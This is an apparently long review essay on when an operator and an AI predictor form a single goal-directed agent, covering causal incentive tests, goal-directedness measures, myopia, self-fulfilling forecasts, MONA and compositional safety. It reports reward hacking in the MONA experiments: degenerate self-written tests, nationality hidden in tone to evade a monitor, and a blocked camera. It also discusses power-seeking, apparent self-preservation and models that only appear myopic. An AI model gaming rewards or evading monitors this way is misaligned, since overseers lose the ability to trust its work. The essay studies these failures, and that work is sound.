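A plausible diagram of the system misses this. Researchers who study an AI system's incentives often diagram its decisions and goals, with arrows for the effects that connect them. The system can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its goal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether this method is reliable, using a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. The critic's decision is its list of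 estimates, and its goal is accuracy. No arrow runs from the estimates to the headline, because the actor's tendency to follow the critic is part of the actor's decision rule, which this kind of diagram leaves out. The readers' anxiety is therefore not on any path from the critic's decision to its goal, so the method finds no incentive to influence readers.

Kenton and colleagues applied their test to the actor-critic system. In the headline example, if the experimenter holds the critic fixed and changes how readers react, the actor behaves as before. If the experimenter holds the actor fixed and makes the same change, the critic's estimates change. The actor therefore responds to readers only through the critic. The algorithm correctly finds two agents: the critic, which aims for accuracy, and the actor, which aims for a high estimate from the critic. The rule about paths doesn't apply to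 this system because it covers only single agents.

They also gave a coarse-grained diagram that leaves out the critic and its estimates. For the website example, this diagram contains a headline, the readers' state, a click and one agent whose goal is clicks. The path from the headline to the click now runs through the readers' state, so the diagram shows the incentive to influence readers.

Kenton and colleagues called this diagram an accurate description of the same system but did not show why. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supplied the proof in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a simpler model as a valid *abstraction* of a detailed one if both predict the same result for every intervention that the simpler model can express. Here the critic's best estimate for an action is its expected reward, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Together,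 they choose the action with the highest expected reward. The two models therefore predict the same results however somebody changes the readers or the reward, and the combined system maximises reward.

The substitution depends on the critic being right. If the critic overrated mild headlines, the system would sometimes pass up clicks, and the simpler model would predict its behavior less accurately. Similarly, the more accurate an operator's predictor is, the better the pair should fit the description of a single agent pursuing the operator's goal. The human case is simpler in one respect, because the operator, unlike the actor, wants the outcome to begin with.

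Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that if none of the parts behind a combined decision would change its rule in response to changes elsewhere, the combination is not an agent either, except in the trivial sense in which anything can be said to maximise a quantity that never varies. The proof assumes that the simpler model preserves every distinction the combined decision-maker can make, and that every setting of the simpler model corresponds to some setting of the parts. Under these assumptions, a frozen predictor and a program that always carries out the predictor's top suggestion do not form an agent unless information about a change can reach one of them and alter what it does.

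A goal-seeking system can still have an incentive to influence people even with a predictor between it and them. Earlier researchers had proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the user model came from. If it came from records of past clicks, it reflects how people's opinions shift in response to recommendations, so a change in those reactions would change the predictions and, through them, what the system recommends.

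### A shared goal does not always make one agent

In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot have the same goal, but only the human knows what it is. For example, a cook might know that dinner is soup, while the robot has to work this out from the ingredients the cook picks up. When Kenton and colleagues ran their algorithm on such a game, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent, a result they call incorrect. The algorithm tells agents apart by their goals, so it works only if decisions that serve the same goal belong to the same agent, which isn't true in an assistance game.

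When an assistant is trained to serve an operator's goals, the algorithm can therefore detect that their decisions adapt in pursuit of something, but it cannot determine how many agents there are.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest checking whether the merged agent would behave as the two parts do. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always get 2. Two separate agents can get stuck with a payoff of 1, because if either switches alone, both get nothing. The merged model leaves this outcome out, so it is not a valid abstraction. If each agent instead chooses assuming the other will respond sensibly, they reach a payoff of 2 and the merged model is valid.

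To form a single agent, the parts need a way to coordinate as well as a common goal. An operator who reads the model's answer before acting can usually coordinate with the model. Two people who query separate copies of a model and act without talking to each other may have no way to coordinate.

Describing several parts as one agent can work to varying degrees, depending on how the parts are connected. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then made some citizens favor less pollution and tried to predict the result by treating each country as one agent. They compared their prediction errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

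| How citizens' preferences determine the pollution level | Change in prediction error when each country counts as one agent |
|---|---|
| A scheme whose payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote decides | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

The citizens were the same under all three rules. Under the first two, the country behaved much like a person with stable preferences of its own. Under the third, the researchers found no useful way to predict it as one agent from the simulated data. An operator who tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to follow the model might be similarly hard to describe as half of a single agent.

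### Four doors

A hypothetical game shows how the boundary affects MEG for an operator and a model. A prize is behind one of four doors, each equally likely. The model sees clues that fully determine the right door, but one time in ten it misreads them and names one of the other three doors, each with equal probability. The operator wants the prize but cannot see the clues, and opens whichever door the model names.

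The pair opens the right door 90% of the time and each wrong door about 3.3% of the time. The best prediction in the MEG calculation has the same probabilities, so the pair scores

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln(0.1/3) + ln 4 ≈ 0.95 nats,

out of a possible ln 4, or 1.39.

Without the model, the operator scores 0. Every way of choosing a door wins a quarter of the time, so wanting the prize gives no reason to choose one door over another. Even an operator who always opens the second door scores 0. A model whose advice everyone ignores also scores 0, because its advice can't affect who gets the prize. Together, the operator and model give considerable evidence of aiming at the prize, though neither gives any alone.

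An observer could also count the model as part of the operator's environment, as most people would count a weather forecast. The operator then sees the name of a door and responds in the best possible way, scoring the full 1.39. Or the observer could count the operator as part of the model's environment. The model's choice of name then determines which door opens, and the same model that scored 0 when nobody acted on its output scores 0.95, like the pair.

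The score also depends on the source of the errors. If the clues were ambiguous and the model made the best possible use of them, the pair might still win 90% of the time, but it would score 1.39, because nobody with those clues could do better. The score depends on the choice of goal as well. If the observer tests whether the model is aiming at a correct answer instead of the prize, even the model that everyone ignores scores 0.95.

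### What happens when empty doors win

Now suppose the organisers change the rules and pay out for opening an empty door. The model still only predicts which door hides the prize, but the operator hears about the change and opens one of the other three doors at random. The operator loses only if the model was wrong and the operator picks the door with the prize, which has a probability of 0.1 × 1/3, or one in thirty.

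| Whose decision the observer examines | MEG when the prize door wins | MEG when empty doors win |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, without advice | 0 | 0 |
| The model, when nobody heeds it | 0 | 0 |
| The model, with the operator as environment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The pair | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| The operator, with the model as environment | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The pair now wins more often than before, but its score falls because three of the four doors now win, which makes success weak evidence of goal-directedness. The model's score stays at 0.95. Naming the prize door is still the most useful thing it could do, since the operator now uses the name to avoid that door. Someone relying on MEG alone might conclude that the model was pursuing the new goal harder than the pair was.

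The causal test separates them. When the payout changed, the operator changed their rule and the model did not. A stricter test would keep the operator on the old rule of opening the named door. A model rewarded in training for its users' winnings would then start naming empty doors after being retrained under the new payout. The predictor would still name the prize door, so its user would win only one time in ten. MEG would not detect this failure either. It would still be 0.95, because reliable losing scores as high as reliable winning, although the signed version would be −0.95.

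The test result for a present-day chatbot might depend on the question. If the operator explains the new payout and asks where the prize is, the answer should stay the same. But if the operator asks which door to open, a competent chatbot will name an empty one. The second question lets the model make part of the choice, and its answer adapts to the goal in the prompt. An evaluator who asked only the first question would miss this adaptation.

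### Whether agency depends on the frame

Some researchers think that no single boundary is the right one. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about what to count. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals and adapts in pursuit of them. They argue that each of these properties depends on the observer's choices.

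An agent's boundary is hard to fix. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Goals are also hard to identify, because even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Adaptation raises a similar problem. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, and an observer has to decide whether this counts as adapting or only as following the rule.

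Abel and colleagues' discussion of the origin of actions cites Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the algorithm identifies the blueprint as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm identifies the thermometer as the decision. Kenton and colleagues find neither result unreasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer.

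Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They instead classify systems by how they process information internally. In the lowest class, a system reacts to its input without memory. In the next, it has internal states but transforms information by a fixed rule. In the third, the system's own activity changes the rule. They hold that only systems in the third class can be agents, though being in that class is not enough to make a system an agent.

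This condition is useful for ruling out simple devices, but it does not settle whether a human and a predictor together form an agent. Kagan and colleagues classify a system by the most complex processing it contains, and a human is presumably in the third class. A human with a predictor therefore passes, but so does a human with any simple object, such as an umbrella. They also acknowledge that the line between a system and its environment is often unclear, especially when one system operates inside another, so somebody still has to choose which system to classify.

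Abel and colleagues seem right that an observer must choose a frame before judging whether something is an agent, and the scores in the four-door game support this. Their claim that the choice is arbitrary is less clearly right. Once an observer has decided what to measure and which changes to consider, it is a matter of fact whether describing the parts as a single agent predicts the results. In the voting simulation, describing countries as agents predicted poorly when a random citizen decided, and an observer's preference for that description would not have changed this.

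### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MEG and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They describe a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it any cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. In another case, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wanted to end up there would look no different from any other.

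MEG gives both mice a score of zero, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence of a goal. The score is misleading only if someone reads it as proof that there is no goal. The model that everyone ignores is like the mouse without cheese. It would score zero whether it was an indifferent predictor or badly wanted the operator to win.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a measure of goals should separate wanting something from being able to get it. MEG does not do this well. The pair in the four-door game scores 0.95 instead of 1.39 because the model misreads clues, even though the operator fully wants the prize. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a newer method that might help, which first estimates a language model's capability and then measures how much of it the model uses when given a goal.

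Their objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry? Would it still want cheese that it could only eat tomorrow? A landlord who uses a predictor to get tenants out raises similar questions. The pair may be aiming at an empty building, a higher rent or getting rid of one particular tenant. All three goals predict the same behaviour until they conflict, as they would if the tenants offered to stay and pay more.

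Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG treats everything outside the decision-maker as environment, and that this fails when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An operator and a model can also respond to each other, since the operator learns when to trust the model, and the model's developers may train it on how operators react. Treating the two as one decision-maker avoids the problem by putting their interaction inside the boundary. That is convenient for an observer who only wants to predict what the pair will do, but an observer who suspects the model of manipulating its operator cannot use that boundary, because the manipulation would take place inside it.

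Inspecting a model's internals is not yet an easy way to identify its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result covers only raw weights in very simple networks, and it does not show that better methods will fail on large ones. But it fits their argument that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

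### Choosing a boundary for a purpose

A relative measurement can still be useful. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Rajcic and Søgaard ask researchers to state their assumptions and to use measures like MEG only where those assumptions are appropriate, but they do not reject such measures as practical tools. Abel and colleagues suggest that one way to choose a frame is by predictive power, in the spirit of Dennett.

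The landlord's tenants want to know what will happen if a court order stops the landlord from turning off the heating. They should draw the boundary around the landlord and the predictor together, because the two together will come up with another measure. The predictor's developers may instead want to know whether it skews its forecasts to get tenants out. They should draw the boundary around the model and its training, hold the landlord's behaviour fixed, and check whether the forecasts change when only the consequences for tenants change.

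Neither group could run these tests as cleanly as the organisers of the four-door game. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and design the environments in which the agent acts, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly into new environments. The developers can come fairly close to meeting the first two conditions by testing the model on thousands of invented buildings. The tenants have one building and one landlord, and may see the human-model pair react to only one court order.

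## Whether short-sightedness and lack of motives survive a far-sighted user

People who call a model safe may mean any of several properties, and an operator's planning affects each differently. A predictor's lack of motives, for example, does little to protect tenants from a landlord who still wants them out after a court order, because the landlord can ask the predictor about the next idea.

| Property | What it depends on | What an operator's planning loop does to it | What remains |
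|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in outcomes | The model's training | The operator has a stake and picks among forecasts accordingly | The forecasts don't lean towards any outcome |
| Myopia | The model's training | Questions about long-run totals make the pair's choices far-sighted | The model gains nothing by setting up later answers |
| Honesty | The model's training and data | The operator can ask how well a lie would work, or pass on only the convenient answers | The model does not try to mislead the operator |
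| No memory between queries | How people run the model | The operator's notes supply the memory | The model cannot carry a scheme forward, except through those notes |
| No power to act | What people connect the model to | The operator acts | Nothing happens until somebody acts or publishes an answer |
| No instrumental aims | The model's training | Money and access enter the plan as useful steps | The model does not seek them for itself |

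Whether a model has memory and the power to act depends mostly on how people use it, because a developer can give the same network a notebook or a bank account without retraining it. If an operator pastes in notes that include the model's own text, an earlier answer can influence a later one. A probability rounded to a whole percentage carries at most 6.7 bits from one query to the next, while a page of explanation can carry thousands, so an operator who copies only the probabilities limits this influence more.

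An honest predictor can still be part of a dishonest pair. Suppose the landlord drafts several versions of a notice that falsely warns of dangerous cladding, asks the predictor how likely the tenants are to leave after reading each one, and posts the version with the highest estimate. The predictor's estimates may be perfectly accurate, but the landlord has used them to deceive the tenants more effectively.

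### A myopic model and a long-term question

Suppose somebody owns an old van and can sell it today for £3,000. Alternatively, the owner can repair it this month, repaint it next month and sell it the month after for £10,000. Ignore the cost of the work, and suppose that the owner values money a month away at 90% of money now. In thousands of pounds, the quick sale is worth 3 and the restored van is worth

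0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

The owner consults a myopic predictor, whose training rewarded only the accuracy of its present answer. The correct answer is the quick sale if the owner asks which option brings in more money this month, and the restoration if the owner asks which has the higher total value. The model is equally myopic in both cases, and its training gives it no more incentive to favour the £10,000 than the £3,000.

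Training rewards a myopic model only for the short-term effects of its answers, but those answers can still be about the distant future. A clerk whose pay depends only on today's paperwork can calculate a pension that starts in 2060. Similarly, an operator can get long-term advice from a myopic model by asking for it.

### How single choices add up to a plan

The operator doesn't need to ask for a plan either. Write r(s, a) for the immediate payoff of action a in situation s, s′ for the situation that follows, and γ for the discount per step. Let V*(s) be the highest total that anyone could expect from situation s onwards. The *Bellman equation* relates the value of one situation to the value of the next:

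V*(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] }.

For the van, V* is 10 once the owner has repaired and repainted it, and 9 after the repair alone. At the start, V* is the larger of 3 and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it is 8.1. The value of the next situation includes everything that could follow from it. A person who always takes the action with the highest total in the braces therefore acts as well as possible over the long run, even though they compare only the actions available now. If a predictor accurately forecasts that total for each action, the operator only has to pick the action with the highest forecast.

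That forecast assumes that the operator will act optimally from then on, which may be false. Suppose the owner tends to abandon vans after the repair, when they are worth nothing. A forecast based on what the owner will actually do is then 3 for the quick sale and 0 for starting the restoration, so the owner sells.

The *policy improvement theorem* covers this case. Let π be the operator's present policy, and let Q^π(s, a) be the total to expect from taking action a now and following π afterwards. If a new policy π′ takes the action with the highest Q^π in every situation, then

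V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every s.

The proof changes the policy one step at a time. Taking the best-rated action now and then returning to the old policy cannot lower the total, because the old policy's own action was among the options. Doing the same at each later step cannot lower it either.

In the van example, the owner also asks what to do with a van that is already repaired. The forecasts are 0 for abandoning it and 9 for repainting it, so the owner resolves to repaint any repaired van. The owner then asks about the original choice again. Given this resolution, an honest forecast for restoration is now 8.1, so the owner restores the van. In any problem with finitely many situations and actions, repeating this procedure leads to an optimal policy.

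*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two results to a learner that optimises only one step ahead. If its reward for each step includes the value of the next situation under an optimal policy, the learner's policy is optimal. If that value is calculated under an expert's policy instead, the learner does at least as well as the expert. An operator who picks the option with the best forecast is in the learner's position, and the predictor supplies the value of the next situation.

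The mathematics requires several things of the operator and the forecasts:

- The question must cover the whole future that matters. A somewhat longer view is not always better. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.
- The operator must describe everything relevant about the situation, such as rust under the van's paint.
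- The operator must ask about the best action. A forecast for every option on a list says nothing about an option that isn't there.
- The goal must stay the same from one step to the next, and its payoffs must add up.
- The forecasts must be accurate for all the options, including those that nobody has tried. If every forecast is within ε of the truth, a single choice can cost at most 2ε, and a long series of them at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.9, that is 20ε, so errors of £100 could cost up to £2,000 in all.

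Real operators rarely meet all these conditions. Those who fall short usually still end up with a long-term plan, but a worse one.

### Money and access as steps in a plan

Suppose the landlord now asks, for each of three possible first steps, how likely most of the tenants are to leave within a year of taking it. The figures are invented, but the pattern is common.

| First step | Forecast chance that most tenants leave |
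|---|---|
| Offer cash from present savings | 35% |
| Borrow money, then offer twice as much | 55% |
| Buy the firm that manages the building and holds its keys and records | 65% |

The forecast for buying the firm is high because of what the landlord could do afterwards, although the purchase itself doesn't make anyone leave. In the Bellman equation, the purchase has a poor immediate payoff but raises the value of the next situation. The plan now begins with gaining control of a company, even though the landlord has asked only about tenants and the predictor has given only honest estimates.

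If one situation offers every option that another does, with the same results, and some further options as well, its best achievable result can't be worse for any goal, because adding items to a list never lowers its maximum. Steps that add options without giving up much, such as raising money or getting access to records, therefore tend to receive good forecasts whatever the operator wants. A charity trying to keep the tenants in their homes might also find that its best first step was to raise money or obtain the records.

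Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that power-seeking and self-preservation are useful for almost any final goal. They raise this as a danger of AI systems with goals, but the same arguments apply when the operator has the goal and the model only supplies the estimates.

The plan can even include what looks like self-preservation. If the landlord has a 65% chance of success with the predictor's continued help and a 40% chance without it, the predictor will forecast better results for steps that protect access to it, such as keeping a private copy or lobbying against a regulator who wants to close the service. To the regulator, the pair would seem to resist being shut down, although the predictor has no preference about its own survival.

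This does not make power-seeking inevitable. An accurate forecast includes the downsides, so borrowing will look like a bad plan if it would probably bankrupt the landlord. For a modest goal such as fixing a tap, calling a plumber is a better plan than buying a plumbing company.

### What the model still has no reason to do

A predictor with no stake in outcomes gains nothing from a longer plan or another query, so it has no reason to exaggerate the value of either or to leave a problem half solved. By contrast, a human consultant who charges by the month may know that a cash offer is the landlord's best chance and still recommend buying the management firm, because the purchase would require a year of advice.

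The loop stops when the landlord stops asking the predictor for help. If the landlord decides to keep the tenants after all, the same predictor will help with that, and neither will keep working towards the old goal. A court, for example, can therefore restrain the pair by changing the landlord's incentives, whereas a model with its own goal of emptying the building might keep looking for ways to do so.

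Myopia alone provides less protection than the absence of any stake. If training rewards a model for pleasing its user, even a myopic model can gain from flattery within a single answer. A model may also only appear myopic. *Partial Agency*, an essay that treats myopia as a partial form of agency, points out that an inner optimiser could give myopic responses throughout training while holding less myopic values. Such a model could give the same answers in testing as a truly myopic one, so an operator who relies on myopia needs evidence about how the model works or how its developers trained it.

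### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the world without further action by the operator, because people hear it. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), illustrated it with a run on a bank. A prophecy can also be self-refuting, meaning that making it lowers the chance that it comes true, as LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* explains.

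People who know about the effect are still subject to it. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) considers a Federal Reserve forecast of recession. A factory owner who understands self-fulfilling prophecies should still hold back on building, because other people will believe the forecast. Automated predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on credit scores, which can make borrowing more expensive and so create the financial distress they are meant to measure. Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*.

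Suppose a widely trusted predictor publishes the chance of a run on a bank this week. If the figure is below 50%, customers stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%. Only two figures, 5% and 99%, are *self-consistent*, meaning that they are still correct after publication.

Choosing between the two forecasts by accuracy would favour the run, which is the worse outcome. When a forecast p is correct, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the probable calm week and 0.0099 for the near-certain run. If training rewarded the predictor for low error on the results of its own published forecasts, even a myopic predictor would therefore favour announcing the run.

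Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made this worry well known among AI alignment researchers through a story about a general-purpose prediction machine. John_Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), describes a version that models most of the world coarsely and adds detail only where this would improve its predictions. Such a machine might never form a detailed model of itself.

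A later essay, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, warns that this may not be enough, because a belief in extremely good predictors could itself lead to self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a machine might represent itself only as "that very accurate forecaster". It would then judge any answer it considered likely to come true, simply because such a forecaster had given it.

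Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for causing the bank run. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor estimates how likely a run would be for each figure q that the scaffold might publish. It treats publishing q as an intervention in the world, not as evidence of what a good forecaster has discovered. For the bank, it estimates a 5% chance of a run if the published figure is below 50%, and a 99% chance if the figure is 50% or higher.

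The predictor makes no choice in producing this list, but an operator who has bet against the bank can use the list to choose which forecast to publish. If the operator publishes 99%, the customers panic and the bet pays off. The published forecast is correct, and all of the predictor's outputs were honest. So whether a predictor that the public trusts has "no power to act" depends on who controls publication.

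### Who picks among several correct answers

One way to avoid the choice is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely a run would be if nobody ever read the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested questions of this kind, which usually have a single answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that the answer describes a world where nobody reads it, when in fact somebody is about to.

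The paper's example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Without a forecast, the chance is 40%. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if published. By the paper's formula, publishing 40% lowers the chance to 31%. If she keeps publishing the updated figure, the chance falls to 23%, then 17%, and on towards 10%. If she had started by publishing 85%, the same process would have raised the chance towards 90%. An operator who keeps asking and publishing can therefore settle the outcome by accident, through the figure they happened to start with.

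Two proposals from 2026 address the choice openly. In one, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold use audited criteria, including a preference for the self-consistent figure with the lowest predicted probability of harm. For the bank, that means publishing 5%.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose forecasting a 50% or higher chance of a traffic jam persuades enough drivers to stay at home that the chance falls to 10%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 90%. The scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest error. Here that is 50%, which is still 40 percentage points too high.

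*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* removes the choice instead. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, and its readers may adopt any part of the set as their own forecast. The set is self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from their doing so or from their hearing nothing. The oracle must report the smallest self-consistent set. Enlarging a set can only add to the probabilities that could result, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest self-consistent set always exists, even for the traffic jam.

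In the bank example, the two proposals can select different forecasts. If customers would stay calm without a forecast, the smallest set contains only 5%, which the harm criterion also selects. If customers are already nervous and there would be a 99% chance of a run without a forecast, the smallest set contains only 99%, even though publishing 5% would calm everyone and prove correct. The smallest-set rule gives the oracle no opportunity to steer, but it doesn't protect the depositors. The harm criterion still selects 5%, but it gives real power to whoever defines harm.

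Giving a set of figures also doesn't take the choice away from the operator. The smallest set for the start-up contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. The paper also describes a more neutral variant that includes every self-consistent figure, which gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. A founder who received that answer could tell her investors about only the 90%.

### A short-sighted learner with a far-sighted overseer

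Since a far-sighted person can get long-term plans out of a short-sighted model, developers might combine the two on purpose. This is the idea behind *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA). Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent a kind of *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Their concern is with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later cheat. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the early action credit for the reward that the cheat brings in, and so strengthens it. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The learner chooses the action with the highest

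r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. This has the same form as the total in the Bellman equation, with the overseer's judgment in place of the value of the next situation. The learner can still follow long plans, but training encourages only the steps whose value the overseer can see.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, and gave both methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether a later reward could strengthen an earlier action.

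*Writing code.* The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned some reward for tests that were valid and correct, and more for a program that passed the model's own tests. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

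After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training did better on the reward that the models could influence, and MONA did better on hidden tests.

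The model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA reached roughly that limit. Ordinary training exceeded it, although a monitor that penalised any reference to nationality found almost nothing. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers made her English and changed nothing else, it instead stressed how little disposable income she had. Changing nationalities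 this way greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not affect MONA's.

In a small grid, an agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It scored a point per box, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box entering the hole. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one. MONA also corrected an agent that initially blocked the camera every time. Without any approval signal, an agent had to optimise over more steps to solve the task at all, so the useful foresight in MONA came from the overseer.

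These results suggest that one benefit of myopia survives a far-sighted partner. Farquhar and colleagues also prove, for a simple model of the process, that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent could still cheat within a single step, for example by flattering the overseer or writing a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. The evidence is limited to two short tasks with an older language model and a toy grid, and the researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems.

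MONA also reduces performance. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move in a match that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn such a move, because an overseer who couldn't see its purpose would not approve it.

The protection depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing its results. In another loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The learner soon began hiding nationality in its tone again, because the copy responded to it. An operator could recreate this problem by rating a chatbot's advice by how well it turned out, if the developers then trained the chatbot on those ratings. Rating the advice by how sensible it seemed beforehand would be safer, though it would reward fewer surprising successes.

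An overseer who finds an action hard to judge might ask a better forecaster. Farquhar and colleagues consider a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well the action will work. In the loan task, the traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why. This accurate forecast would then lead the overseer to approve the cheat. An honest predictor could give the same forecast for the same reason. The overseer could discover the problem by asking whether the summary would have been different for an English applicant, but only if they thought to ask.

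## Whether checking each part shows that the whole is safe

An organisation that gives a model to thousands of employees can't examine every answer, so it usually checks the parts in advance. Evaluators test the model, and the organisation vets its staff. Passing both checks doesn't show that the staff can use the model safely, although checks of a different kind can show this.

### The smallest counterexample

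*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a three-item example to show why checking each part does not establish that the whole is safe. One part of a system has capability u₁, another has capability u₂, and whoever has both can bring about a forbidden result f. Neither part can reach f alone, so each passes its check, but the two parts together can reach f.

Suppose a hospital clerk has a login to the patient database but can't write the query that would list the home address of everyone with a particular illness. A model can write the query but has no login. An auditor who checks the clerk and the model separately will correctly conclude that neither could produce the list alone, even though they could produce it together.

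Spera makes this exact with the idea of *closure*. Start with a set of capabilities A and some rules of the form "anyone who has everything in S can also get everything in T". Add to A whatever the rules unlock, apply the rules again to the larger set, and stop when nothing new appears. The result is the closure of A, or cl(A), and A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden. The only rule in the counterexample is that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f, so

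cl({u₁}) = {u₁},

cl({u₂}) = {u₂},

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

In a longer example, a travel assistant starts with two capabilities: understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds it has twelve, including booking a flight, which requires both a price and a visa check.

Engineers often draw dependencies as a diagram of arrows, where an arrow from u to v means that u is enough to get v. Such a diagram cannot represent the clerk's case. Anything reachable in it can be reached by following arrows from a single capability, so the part with that capability could get there alone. Two parts that are safe separately will therefore always look safe together. An arrow from the login to the address list would wrongly imply that every clerk with a login can produce the list. An analyst can add an artificial node that stands for having both capabilities, as Spera accepts,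 but only after noticing that the combination matters.

The mathematics is elementary, and Spera acknowledges that the observation is not new. Logicians worked out the same kind of inference in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how people gain privileges by combining permissions. Spera works for the Californian company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so claims that those methods are needed call for caution. Readers can check the counterexample themselves in a minute.

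Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that require several software tools, taken from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them (47.4% for one benchmark and 36.5% for the other), at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. Steps with joint requirements are therefore common, so a diagram of single arrows would misdescribe many ordinary tasks. The percentages do not measure how many tasks are unsafe. An automated rule identified most of the joint requirements, and people checked a tenth of the records. Spera plans to repeat the analysis on two more datasets but has not yet reported the results.

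Closure describes what a pair could do, but the pair's goal determines which of those things it will try to do. The clerk and the model could produce the address list on any working day, but they won't until somebody wants it. The corresponding problem for goals is emergent agency, in which a combination acquires a goal that none of its parts had.

### Verdicts and inventories

Spera concludes that an architecture that relies only on checking components has no formal guarantee of safety. This is right if each check only judges a part safe or unsafe, because two parts judged safe can still form an unsafe pair. But an auditor could instead list what each part can do. Anybody could then compute the closure of the pair from the clerk's list, the model's list and the rules, without testing the two together.

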